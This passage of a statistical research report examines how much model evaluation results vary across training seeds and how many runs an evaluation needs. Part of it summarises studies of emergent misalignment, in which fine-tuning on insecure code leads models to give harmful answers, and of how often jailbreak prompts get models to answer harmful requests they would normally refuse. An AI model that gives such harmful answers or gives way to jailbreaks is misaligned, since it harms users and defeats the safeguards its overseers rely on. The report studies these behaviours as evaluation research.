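The variation was also large compared with the differences people use to rank models. On StereoSet, which measures stereotyped associations, the five pretrained checkpoints differed by up to 3.35 points. This was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data.

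### Seed variance in larger pretraining runs

Later work repeated the pretraining of models that generate text. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each, changing only the initial weights. Their "seed variance" is a standard deviation, averaged over 21 training checkpoints. It was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, a test with 10,042 questions about how a passage continues, and 2.15 points on COPA, which has only 100 questions, about cause and effect.

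For a single model, the choice of questions gave a standard error of about 0.5 points on HellaSwag and 4.2 on COPA, roughly twice the figure for the seed in each case. Much of this error cancels when two models answer the same questions, so Madaan and colleagues recommend using the smaller seed figure to decide between two sets of training data. That figure leaves out variation from data order, which they kept fixed, and all their tests measure ability rather than safety. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large variation on some benchmarks across eight seeds of a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters, though HellaSwag was again fairly stable.

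Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly consistent, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers whose training loss had jumped suddenly. With a flat prior, two outliers in ten runs give a 95% credible interval of 6 to 52% for the chance that another run of that size would be an outlier. A next-run interval based on only the eight ordinary runs would not account for this risk.

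### Misalignment and refusals across seeds

Safety tests of chatbots add another source of variation, because the software usually picks each word at random from the model's probabilities. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluates nine models 20 times on each of three mathematics tests. The models' weights stayed the same, but their accuracy had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on tests of only 30 or 40 questions.

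This makes some reports of seed variation hard to interpret. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a model with about a billion parameters scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness after the same fine-tuning with different seeds. Because the researchers also sampled the answers at random, the difference combines the effects of the seed and the sampling. Collecting many answers to each prompt reduces the part due to sampling.

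Too few seeds can be just as much of a problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds, and compared their alignment scores on a scale of 0 to 10. Two models were significantly more misaligned after the insecure code on both seeds, three on only one seed, and the other seven on neither.

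They call the three mixed cases inconsistent, but this doesn't establish that the seeds really differed. For the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, the effect was 1.34 points on one seed and 2.29 on the other, and only the second was significant. Two seeds also give almost no information about the average over seeds. For the main version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the largest effects (3.06 and 4.42 points), the t formula gives a 95% interval from about −5 to 12 points. The evidence that this model is susceptible comes from the many answers tested within each run, so it applies only to those two runs.

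It is also unclear how much the course of fine-tuning matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task. They found no strong run that combined better general alignment with a similar or lower training loss. This is some evidence against a large effect, although they varied the schedule, not the seed.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) is the most informative study for this report because it repeats both pretraining and safety training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues took models with a billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different data recipes with three random seeds each. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts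 designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse.

The first measure was how often each model failed to refuse. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the pretraining run's share is 16% to 59%. Using a single model's failure rate to estimate the average for its recipe gave a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Comparing two recipes using one model from each therefore gave the wrong order in 23.4% of cases, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe.

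The pretraining run had an even clearer effect on which prompts succeeded. Between two models that differed only in the safety-training seed, the success rates of individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984. A new pretraining run on the same data lowered this to 0.811, and a different data recipe lowered it only slightly more, to 0.779. The effect w_ji of a particular model on a particular item would therefore be too large to leave out of the Bayesian model above. Jailbreaks found on one checkpoint still largely carry over to others. The tenth of prompts that succeeded most often against one model succeeded only about 7% less often against a model from another pretraining run on the same data. The best attack template carried over less reliably. The most successful of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most successful on the other in 27% of pairs from different pretraining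 runs, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in the safety-training seed.

Reusing the same seed would not remove these differences. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, on hardware and software different from the original's. The average pairwise correlation among the three models was only 0.844. The two repeats shared hardware and software, yet their correlation was barely higher than this average, so tiny differences in the order of parallel calculations seem to be enough to produce a different model.

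A larger error affects all 150 models. The program that judged the answers gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, but a check against human labels lowered this to 27.8%. Intervals based on variation between seeds don't account for this kind of error. The finding about which prompts succeed is more reliable, since human labels on four of the models showed the same pattern.

### When only one large model exists

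Even at 7 billion parameters, each of Madaan and colleagues' runs took about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, according to Chang and colleagues. The developer of a much larger model will usually have one pretraining run. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes less compute, but it leaves out the variation from pretraining.

For each stress test, the underspecification study reports an F ratio, which compares the variance between pretrained checkpoints with the variance within them. With 20 fine-tunings per checkpoint, the variance due to pretraining is about (F − 1)/20 times the variance due to fine-tuning. The table uses this formula for BERT and Chang and colleagues' shares for refusals. Its last column compares the standard deviation from repeating only fine-tuning with the standard deviation from repeating both pretraining and fine-tuning.

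| Measure | Share of seed variance due to pretraining | Standard deviation from fine-tuning alone, relative to both stages |
|---|---|---|
| HANS accuracy | 16% | 91% |
| Gender bias in pronoun resolution | 26% | 86% |
| Gender bias in sentence similarity | 30% | 84% |
| MNLI accuracy with spelling errors | 55% | 67% |
| Average rate of non-refusal | 63% | 61% |

These shares are rough because each row is based on only five or three pretraining seeds, but they suggest that repeated fine-tuning can give a reasonable next-run interval for some measures and a badly overconfident one for others. Someone with a single pretrained model can't tell which case applies.

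More fine-tuning runs don't remove the gap either. If Chang and colleagues' shares also apply to the judge's uncorrected scores, the standard deviation is about 2.7 points from pretraining and 2.1 from safety training. Six safety-training runs on one pretrained model would then estimate the recipe's average with a standard error of about 2.9 points, and more runs on that model could not lower it below 2.7. Two runs on each of three pretrained models would lower the standard error to 1.8.

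Another option that requires less compute is to repeat only the end of pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% trained and finished its training three times, on different data each time. The average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. But the three versions shared their initial weights and the first 90% of their training, so we can infer little from this about how much three full runs would differ.

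The remaining option is to borrow the variance from smaller models. Chang and colleagues offer some support for this, since a new pretraining run lowered the correlation between models by similar amounts at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters (0.204, 0.211 and 0.171). But the outliers in PolyPythias appeared only at the largest size, and Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. In Jordan's experiments, the real variation between fine-tuning runs was ten times as large for BERT-Large as for BERT-Base.

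Borrowing is therefore an assumption, and in a Bayesian model it is the prior on the variation between runs. Suppose a large model fails to refuse 20% of jailbreak prompts, measured so thoroughly that test error is negligible. If we borrow a standard deviation of 3.4 points from the billion-parameter models, the 95% mean interval is 13 to 27% and the next-run interval is 11 to 29%. If the true standard deviation is twice as large, a mean interval of that width has only about a 67% chance of containing the average across runs. A single run provides no information about the variation between runs, so the data can't correct the mistake. The checkpoint interval doesn't depend on the borrowed figure.

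## Repeated training runs: how many are needed and when one misleads

With small models, researchers can measure the variation between runs directly by training the same model many times. Two studies from 2026 did this on a large scale. Both measure prediction quality rather than adversarial robustness, but they show what can go wrong when researchers summarise a training procedure by one run, or by a mean and a standard deviation.

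### When more data makes one run less reliable

In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan and colleagues trained small networks to predict quantities such as the demand for shared bicycles in Seoul. Each network outputs a probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score measures how far that distribution is from the true value, and lower is better. For each of six datasets and nine training-set sizes, they trained every method 50 times, with a new training set and a new seed each time, and scored each run on the same test data.

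For single networks, scores often varied more over part of the range as the training set grew, though we might expect them to vary less. The table gives the scores on Kin8nm, a dataset about the movement of a robot arm.

| Training examples | Single network: mean | Single network: standard deviation | Monte Carlo dropout: mean | Monte Carlo dropout: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
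| 100 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

At 500 examples, a single run had a typical error of 40.4% relative to the average of all 50 runs, and came within 10% of that average 14.0% of the time. On the Seoul data, the peak was at 100 examples, where Zhan and colleagues report a relative error of 93.6% and a 5.9% chance of coming within 10% of the average.

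The 93.6% relative error may be wrong. The paper defines relative error as the standard deviation divided by the mean, and its table of means and standard deviations gives 0.48/0.95, or about 51%. The reported relative errors disagree with that table for all four methods on the Seoul data but match it on the other datasets. Even if the correct figure is 51%, a single run is a poor estimate of the average.

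The same definition also weakens their finding of correlations above 0.96 between the variance of the scores and the error of a single run. A high correlation is almost guaranteed because the error is computed from the standard deviation. They recommend the variance as a warning sign, but computing it already requires repeated runs.

Their five-network ensembles hint at how much of the variation comes from the seed rather than from the redrawn training data. The members of an ensemble share a training set but not a seed, so averaging them should reduce only the seed's effect. On Kin8nm at 500 examples, the standard deviation was 0.34 for single networks and 0.15 for ensembles. That matches 0.34/√5, the value expected if the seed caused nearly all of the variation. On Tetouan, a dataset of a city's electricity use, the standard deviation at 20 examples was 1.03 for single networks and 1.01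 for ensembles, so the training data probably mattered more there. This comparison is rough because an ensemble's score is not the average of its members' scores.

The loss function probably causes the peaks. Each network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ², and the gradient that corrects μ is proportional to (y − μ)/σ². A network with poor predictions can lower its loss by raising σ², but this weakens the correction to μ, and the run may get stuck. Zhan and colleagues tried a modified loss, β-NLL, in which the correction is divided by σ instead of σ². The variance then fell steadily with more data on all three datasets. On Kin8nm, training four times as long or keeping the best of ten networks did not produce a steady fall.

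They found no such peaks on four classification datasets, where the networks don't predict a variance. Most robustness tests involve classifiers, so these results don't give us reason to expect the same peak in a robustness score. But the results do show that enough runs for one training size may be far too few for another.

### A hundred seeds per experiment

Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments on image classifiers and models that forecast time series, such as road traffic and weather. In each experiment, they trained the model 100 times on the same data, changing only the seed. They tested 122 of the resulting score distributions for normality, and 71 failed (12 of the 28 for image classification and 59 of the 94 for forecasting). By their measure, 39 of the 71 departed from normality by a large amount, and 37 of those 39 were for forecasting.

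The scores of image classifiers also depart from normality, though usually only mildly. The paper concludes that the evidence for systematic non-normality is specific to forecasting, because only there did significantly more than half of the distributions fail the test. One half is a strange benchmark, because the test rejected 12 of the 28 image distributions and would have rejected only one or two if all had been normal.

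The tails differed more. Coakley and Gundersen counted a run as an outlier if its score fell outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times that half's width (the interquartile range). In 100 runs, a normal distribution puts about 0.35 beyond each limit. The image classifiers averaged 1.0 unusually bad runs and 0.86 unusually good ones. The forecasting models averaged 2.83 unusually bad runs and 0.36 unusually good ones, so only their bad runs exceeded the rate for a normal distribution.

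Model size had no consistent effect. For image classifiers, no difference between larger and smaller models was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Among forecasting models, the smaller model had the narrower range in 111 of 138 pairwise comparisons, but the larger more often had fewer bad outliers. Much of this pattern came from the largest and smallest models. The comparisons also reuse the same distributions, so their p-values overstate the evidence.

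Longer training reduced the variation between seeds for some models and increased it for others. For ResNet20, a small image classifier, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst seeds fell from 11.04 points after 10 epochs to 1.18 after 200. For the forecasting model Autoformer, the gap in error grew from 0.088 after one epoch to 0.269 after ten.

Coakley and Gundersen recommend early stopping, which ends training when performance on separate data stops improving. Their results support this for Autoformer, which had a gap of only 0.064 with early stopping. But for NLinear, a simple linear forecaster, the gap on the same dataset was 0.0008 when every run lasted ten epochs and 0.0269 with early stopping, probably because some runs stopped too soon. This adds to the suspicion that Le and Cao's stopping rule contributed to the differences between their networks.

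### What a mean and standard deviation leave out

NLinear's results also show how a normal interval can fail. When the model forecast electricity transformer temperatures 336 steps ahead on the ETTh2 dataset, its average error over 100 seeds was 0.4277, with a standard deviation of 0.0062. The normal formula gives an interval of about 0.415 to 0.440 for the next run's error. The published range and skewness imply that the best run had an error of about 0.424 and the worst about 0.485. The lower third of the interval therefore contains no runs, and the worst run is about nine standard deviations above the mean.

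NLinear had the lowest average error of the four models on this task, so someone choosing by the mean would pick it. TSMixer had the second-lowest average error, 0.4299, but none of its 100 runs had an error above 0.442.

A study with ten seeds would miss NLinear's worst run nine times out of ten, and would then usually report a standard deviation less than half as large. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for programs that learn by trial and error, reports similar underestimates on two of eight tasks, where the 95% interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

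Non-normal scores distort the mean interval less than the next-run interval, because the average of many runs is approximately normal even when the individual runs are not. The next-run interval depends on the distribution of individual scores, so if its assumed shape is wrong, adding runs makes the estimate more precise without correcting the shape.

### How many runs

The table shows how the intervals change with the number of runs k. The widths use the t formulas and assume normal scores without measurement error. The last column doesn't assume any particular distribution. (These calculations, and those in the rest of this section unless credited to a source, are not from the papers.)

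| Runs | Mean interval, ± standard deviations | Next-run interval, ± standard deviations | Chance that the next run is worse than all so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 4.97 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 3.04 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 19 | 0.48 | 2.16 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 2.03 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.99 | 1% |

Beyond about ten runs, the interval for the mean narrows roughly in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The interval for the next run levels off at ±1.96 standard deviations. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports an uncertainty of ±0.38 in the quality score from a single training run of an image generator. It calls for at least 25 training seeds to bring this below ±0.1, although 15 would be enough by its own figures, since (0.38/0.1)² is 14.4.

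The last column comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose the runs are exchangeable, meaning every order of their scores is equally likely, and that there are no ties. Among k past runs and one new run, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the new run is the worst with probability 1/(k + 1). An evaluator therefore needs 19 runs to reduce the chance that the next one scores below all of them to 5%. For a two-sided interval, the range from the lowest to the highest past score contains the next one with probability (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is only 82% for ten runs and reaches 95% at 39.

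This is a prediction interval rather than a credible interval, because it uses no prior. The 5% is an average over all the batches of 19 runs the evaluator might have drawn. In some batches even the worst run is unusually good, and more than 5% of future runs will fall below it. The evaluator needs 59 runs to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future runs will fall below the worst so far. The rule also doesn't estimate how much worse the next run could be.

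The runs are not exchangeable if the evaluator changes the code partway through or discards runs that went badly. Like Cho's interval, the rule predicts only the next network's score on the same test inputs, not its true robustness.

To compare two procedures, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate s, the standard deviation of the paired difference. If Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, about 7.85 × s²/Δ² pairs give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. When Δ is half of s, that is 32 pairs. But a pilot of ten seeds leaves s uncertain, so the number of pairs needed could be anywhere from about half to more than three times that estimate.

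The number of seeds needed also depends on the score. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents with and without memory to find an object in a small grid world, using 30 seeds for each. About ten paired seeds would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task would need about a hundred, because 76% of the verdict's variance came from randomness in the evaluation episodes. Averaging three evaluations of each agent would cut both the verdict's variance and the number of seeds by about half. Repeating the evaluation three times took about one minute per agent, whereas training took five or six.

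An ensemble meant to represent a training procedure may need more members than the usual five. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, trained 1,600 small image classifiers that differed only in seed. They compared the outputs of ensembles with the average distribution of outputs over 800 other networks. Of the five-member ensembles, 89% came within the chosen tolerance, as did all of the 30-member ensembles. A stricter tolerance would have required 100 members.

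### Splitting a fixed budget

An evaluator who wants a narrow mean interval can spend compute on more training runs or on more test inputs for each network. Let σ_w² be the variance of a single pass-or-fail result within one network, c_train the cost of a run and c_test the cost of testing one input. If each of k networks faces its own N random inputs, the variance of the overall average and the total cost are

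V = (τ² + σ_w²/N)/k and C = k(c_train + N·c_test).

Replacing k in the first formula by C/(c_train + N·c_test) leaves two terms that depend on N. One is proportional to N·τ²·c_test and the other to σ_w²·c_train/N. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

N\* = √[(c_train/c_test) × (σ_w²/τ²)].

*The Implementation Lottery* (2026) applies this calculation to computer programs and seeds, and credits it to a 1977 book by Cochran. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) applies it to prompts and repeated answers from a language model, and notes that one answer per prompt is best if a new prompt adds no fixed overhead. Similarly, if training took no time or compute, it would be best to test each network on a single input.

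This example uses the variances estimated earlier from Le and Cao's results and assumes that training a network takes an hour and verifying one input takes two minutes. Their design of ten networks with 100 inputs each would then take about 43 hours. For MNIST at a radius of 0.007, σ_w² is 0.166 and τ² is 0.082, so N\* is about 8. For Mars at a radius of 0.0006, where the networks differ much less, N\* is about 79. The table shows what the same 43 hours would achieve if split differently between training and verification.

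| Inputs per network | Networks | Standard error, MNIST (points) | Standard error, Mars (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 26 | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 16 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 5 | 12.9 | 2.1 |

On MNIST, using 34 networks instead of ten would cut the standard error from 9.1 to 5.5 points. On Mars, the original split between networks and inputs per network was close to the best. The exact optimum matters little, and 20 inputs per network would be a sensible choice if the variances were unknown in advance.

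These figures assume that each network is tested on a different random set of inputs, which avoids the shared-input error in Le and Cao's design. If all 34 MNIST networks were tested on the same eight digits, the standard error could be as high as 15 points. For the Mars networks, testing each one on its own 100 images would lower the standard error from as much as 5 points to 1.9 with no extra compute. An evaluator comparing two procedures should still give both the same inputs.

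The best split for the mean interval is a poor one for the other two. With only eight inputs per network, the interval for any one checkpoint would be very wide. The lowest of the 34 scores would also partly reflect an unlucky set of inputs, so it would be a bad guide to how poor the next network might be. If the next run matters most, the evaluator should test each network on enough inputs to make the noise in its score small compared with τ. If only one checkpoint will ever be used, the evaluator should devote the whole testing budget to it.

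## Whether retrained networks are draws from a posterior

Choosing a number of runs treats retraining as sampling but doesn't specify the distribution being sampled. Cho describes each run as a draw from the posterior over weights, so ten retrained networks would be ten samples from a Bayesian neural network. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) likewise treats networks trained from separate random starts as a Monte Carlo approximation to the posterior, so averaging over the networks approximates averaging over the posterior.

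The credible intervals for retrained models assume only that the runs are exchangeable draws from an unknown run distribution about which the evaluator has a prior. This is a weaker assumption than that retrained networks are draws from a posterior.

### De Finetti's theorem

Exchangeability means only that every order of the results is equally likely, so an evaluator needn't treat the results as independent. For example, an evaluator who doesn't know how often a training procedure succeeds will think a pass more likely after seeing one.

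In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeable beliefs always have a simple structure. For yes-or-no results that could continue indefinitely, the probability of any particular sequence with z passes in k runs must have the form

P(sequence) = ∫ qᶻ(1 − q)ᵏ⁻ᶻ π(q) dq.

The evaluator's probabilities are the same as if chance had first picked a pass rate q from a distribution π, called the prior, and each run had then passed independently with probability q. If π is flat, the first run passes with probability 1/2, the second passes with probability 2/3 if the first did, and an eleventh passes with probability 11/12 after ten passes. The Beta calculation for loan explanations uses the same formula with the Jeffreys prior as π. When each run produces a score instead of a pass or a fail, the unknown quantity is a whole distribution of scores.

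The formula doesn't include network weights or a prior over them. An evaluator who accepts exchangeability and chooses π can therefore compute a credible interval for q or for the next run without knowing how training works. The theorem doesn't help the evaluator choose π, and that choice matters most when there are few runs.

If retraining did sample the weight posterior, the results would also be evidence about the true relationship between images and labels, provided that the network could represent that relationship and the prior over weights is reasonable. For example, if 70% of retrained networks kept the same class throughout a ball around some image, there would be a 70% probability that the true most likely class stays the same throughout that ball. If we assume only that the retrained networks are exchangeable, 70% is just an estimate of how often this training procedure produces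 networks that are robust there.

### Why the two distributions differ

A prior and a likelihood define the posterior, while the run distribution comes from an algorithm A that turns the data D and a seed s into weights, w = A(D, s). Changing the learning rate or the distribution of starting weights changes A, and usually the run distribution, but not the posterior. Le and Cao stop training at a fixed test accuracy, a rule that also helps determine their run distribution but is not part of the prior or the likelihood.

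When a model has a single best fit, the run distribution has no spread, however uncertain the posterior is. Jain and Bates simulated logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They drew 100 curves from the posterior, and the curves differed because the data were limited. They also refitted the model to 100 bootstrapped datasets and got a very similar set of curves. Retraining on the original data with 100 new seeds would have produced the same curve every time, because any competent optimiser finds the one best fit.

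Neural networks have many good solutions, so different seeds lead to different networks, but the optimiser doesn't necessarily reach each kind of solution in proportion to its posterior probability. For example, 80% of runs could end in a region where networks are robust, even if that region's posterior probability is only 30%. More runs would estimate the 80% more precisely but give no information about the 30%. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the variety within an ensemble depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and its settings, and concludes that ensembles are "hardly accepted as a Bayesian method".

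Ordinary training also finds only one point within each region. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) calls this the main drawback of ensembles, because they give no estimate of the uncertainty around each solution. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes anchored ensembling, which pulls each network's weights towards its own random draw from the prior. The aim is to bring retraining closer to posterior sampling.

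Some training procedures have no clear posterior from which their networks could be drawn. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) left out random distortions of the training images because the resulting objective has no clean interpretation as a likelihood. It also replaced batch normalisation, which makes a network's output for one training example depend on the others in its batch.

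### Comparing ensembles with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The argument for the Bayesian view is that networks trained from different seeds reach different regions of the posterior, while a standard variational approximation usually covers only one. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) gives this as the reason ensembles often predict better than variational methods, but accepts that even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the true posterior.

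Izmailov and colleagues tested how closely ensembles match the posterior in practice. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posterior of a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs. The calculation ran on 512 of Google's TPU chips, produced 720 samples in three chains, and used as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. They then compared the samples' averaged predictions with those of methods that need less computation, using two measures. Agreement is the share of test images on which two methods choose the same class. Total variation is how far apart their class probabilities are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different.

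| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Total variation from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 ordinary networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
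| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |

The ordinary networks were trained with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of data. Langevin dynamics adds noise to those adjustments so that the weights keep moving around the posterior instead of settling. The agreement and total variation in the first row compare one chain with the other two, so they show roughly how close a perfect method could come.

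Measured by agreement, the ensemble covers about 70% of the distance from one ordinary network to that limit (a percentage not given in the paper), and it is closer to the posterior average than variational inference, which most researchers accept as Bayesian. The paper's text says that the ensemble beats Langevin dynamics on total variation for ordinary images, but Langevin dynamics does slightly better in the paper's table. The reference is also imperfect, since about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard convergence check but some of the weights clearly did not.

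*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results as a reference. In several settings, ensembles that combined retraining with random methods such as dropout came closer to the posterior than plain ensembles did, so retraining alone seems to miss part of the posterior.

These comparisons use averaged predictions, but an interval for robustness depends on how individual networks vary. Suppose half of the networks in one collection give a class a probability of 0.9 and the rest give it 0.1, while every network in another collection gives it 0.5. Both collections have an average of 0.5. Close agreement between averages therefore doesn't show that r(m) has the same distribution over retrained networks as over the posterior.

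Results on images corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage give a more direct reason for doubt. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the best accuracy on clean images and the worst on corrupted ones. Its agreement with the ensemble also fell to 79.3%, compared with 86.0% between its own chains. Cardelli and colleagues had found Hamiltonian Monte Carlo the most robust of three methods on traffic signs, but they tested adversarial attacks and did not include ordinary retraining. Neither study supports using retrained networks to estimate how robust posterior samples are.

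Good predictions aren't strong evidence that retrained networks are draws from a posterior either. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that large plain ensembles generally matched or beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on data like the training data. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) found that plain ensembles provided most of the gain available from averaging over models. These are good reasons to use ensembles, but a method can predict well without matching the posterior. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), posterior averages predicted worse than ordinary networks on two tasks. Izmailov and colleagues got the opposite result on the same tasks, and attribute the earlier result largely to random distortion of training images.

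### Seeds and training data compared

Jain and Bates approached ensembles from frequentist statistics and asked which source of uncertainty they measure. Their measure is based on entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads its probability over several classes. For a set of networks with predictions p, it is

I = H(average of p) − average of H(p).

If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, their average prediction is evenly split and has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so I, the difference, is 0.53 bits. If both networks are evenly split, I is zero because their predictions are the same, even though each is uncertain.

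To separate the two sources, they created several bootstrapped versions of a training set by randomly weighting its examples, then trained several networks with different seeds on each version. Disagreement between networks trained on the same version measures the effect of the seed, while disagreement between the versions' average predictions measures the effect of the data. With ten versions, ten seeds per version, and an ordinary ensemble of ten for comparison, this takes 110 networks.

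They did this for CIFAR-10, ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), ISIC (images of skin lesions) and AG News (news articles in four categories). The fourth column of the table is the slope of a line fitted across test examples, with the data effect plotted against the seed effect.

| Dataset | Training examples | Seeds per version | Data effect relative to seed effect | Without leftover seed noise |
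|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| ISIC | 900 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The seed contributed more than the data on all four tasks. The last column, which is not in the paper, suggests that the difference is even larger. It corrects for the seed variance left in the averages, which the method counts as a data effect. About a tenth of the seed variance remains in an average over ten seeds, and a quarter remains in an average over four. The correction is rough because it treats I as if it were a variance. Even with this correction, the seed effect is probably understated for ISIC and AG News, because all networks for each task started from one pretrained model.

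The ordinary ensembles gave values of I that were 83 to 94% as large as the seed effect, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96 between the two. They therefore measure mainly the effect of the seed. (One line in the paper's introduction credits them with the data effect, but this appears to be a slip.)

Jain and Bates go further and argue that ensembles succeed because they capture most of an estimate of Bayesian uncertainty that is correct for large samples. Their proof that the estimate is correct assumes that the model class is right and that the data can identify a single best set of parameters, and they acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. If both held, an optimiser that found the best fit would give the same predictions with every seed, so the seed effect would be zero. The theorem therefore supports the smaller part of the estimate, which comes from the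 data, but doesn't show that the larger part, which comes from seeds, approximates a posterior.

### What an interval over seeds omits

An interval over seeds holds the training data constant. If somebody will retrain on new data from the same population, the next network's robustness has the variance

Var(r) = Var(μ_D) + E[τ_D²],

where μ_D and τ_D² are the mean and variance across seeds for a training set D. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, use the same split for a network's predictions, and show that averaging m runs divides the seed term by m but leaves the data term unchanged. (They later described the paper as preliminary and some of its assumptions as too restrictive, but this split needs only the law of total variance.) The mean over a thousand seeds can therefore be very precise for one training set and still be wrong for the next.

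Nobody has established that the ratios Jain and Bates report also apply to the variance of robustness. If they do, including new training data would widen a next-run interval by about 10 to 25%. The loan explanations made robust to new seeds did markedly worse when the training data changed, which is a reason to be cautious about this estimate.

Cho suggests including the training data by drawing a bootstrap sample from the whole dataset, splitting it into training and test parts, training and testing a model, and repeating. Because the resampling comes before the split, copies of one example can end up in both parts. With 80% of the sample used for training, about 55% of the test examples would also appear in the training part (1 − e^(−0.8), a calculation not in the lecture note), so the test scores would be too good. Splitting the original data first and then resampling each part avoids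 the problem.

An interval over seeds also doesn't apply to other architectures, unless the evaluator varies the architecture between runs, as Stępka and colleagues did. And it can't reveal a mistake that every run makes. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on artificial data in which the true curve oscillates rapidly in one region with almost no noise. Regularisation, which discourages complicated fits, made all the networks miss the oscillations in the same way. Because their predictions were similar, the ensemble's estimate of uncertainty about the curve was low. Each network also predicted how noisy the data were, and the error appeared in these noise estimates instead.

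A wrong model class does less damage to an interval for robustness than to an interval for the true curve. The evaluator tests each network's robustness directly, so the mean interval can be accurate for a training procedure even if all its networks are wrong in the same way. In that case, the interval describes how consistently the networks give their answers, not whether those answers are right.

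### Epistemic or aleatoric

Some researchers call seed variation epistemic (due to ignorance), and others call it aleatoric (due to chance). Both groups cite *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) for the distinction, but they apply it to different unknowns.

Jiménez and colleagues treat the true distribution of labels for a given input as the unknown. Randomness in training doesn't affect that distribution, so they regard differences between retrained networks as errors in estimating it. They call uncertainty epistemic if changing the learning algorithm can reduce it, even when more data can't. Huang and colleagues also call the uncertainty from random training epistemic, and their formula shows how averaging over runs reduces it.

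Coakley and Gundersen call the variation in a model's performance aleatoric because random effects in training cause it. They say researchers have mostly observed this variation without trying to reduce it, but they see no reason why it couldn't be reduced. This is compatible with the usual description of aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible if the training procedure is part of the definition. A longer training schedule may give less variable results, but it is a different procedure with a different run distribution.

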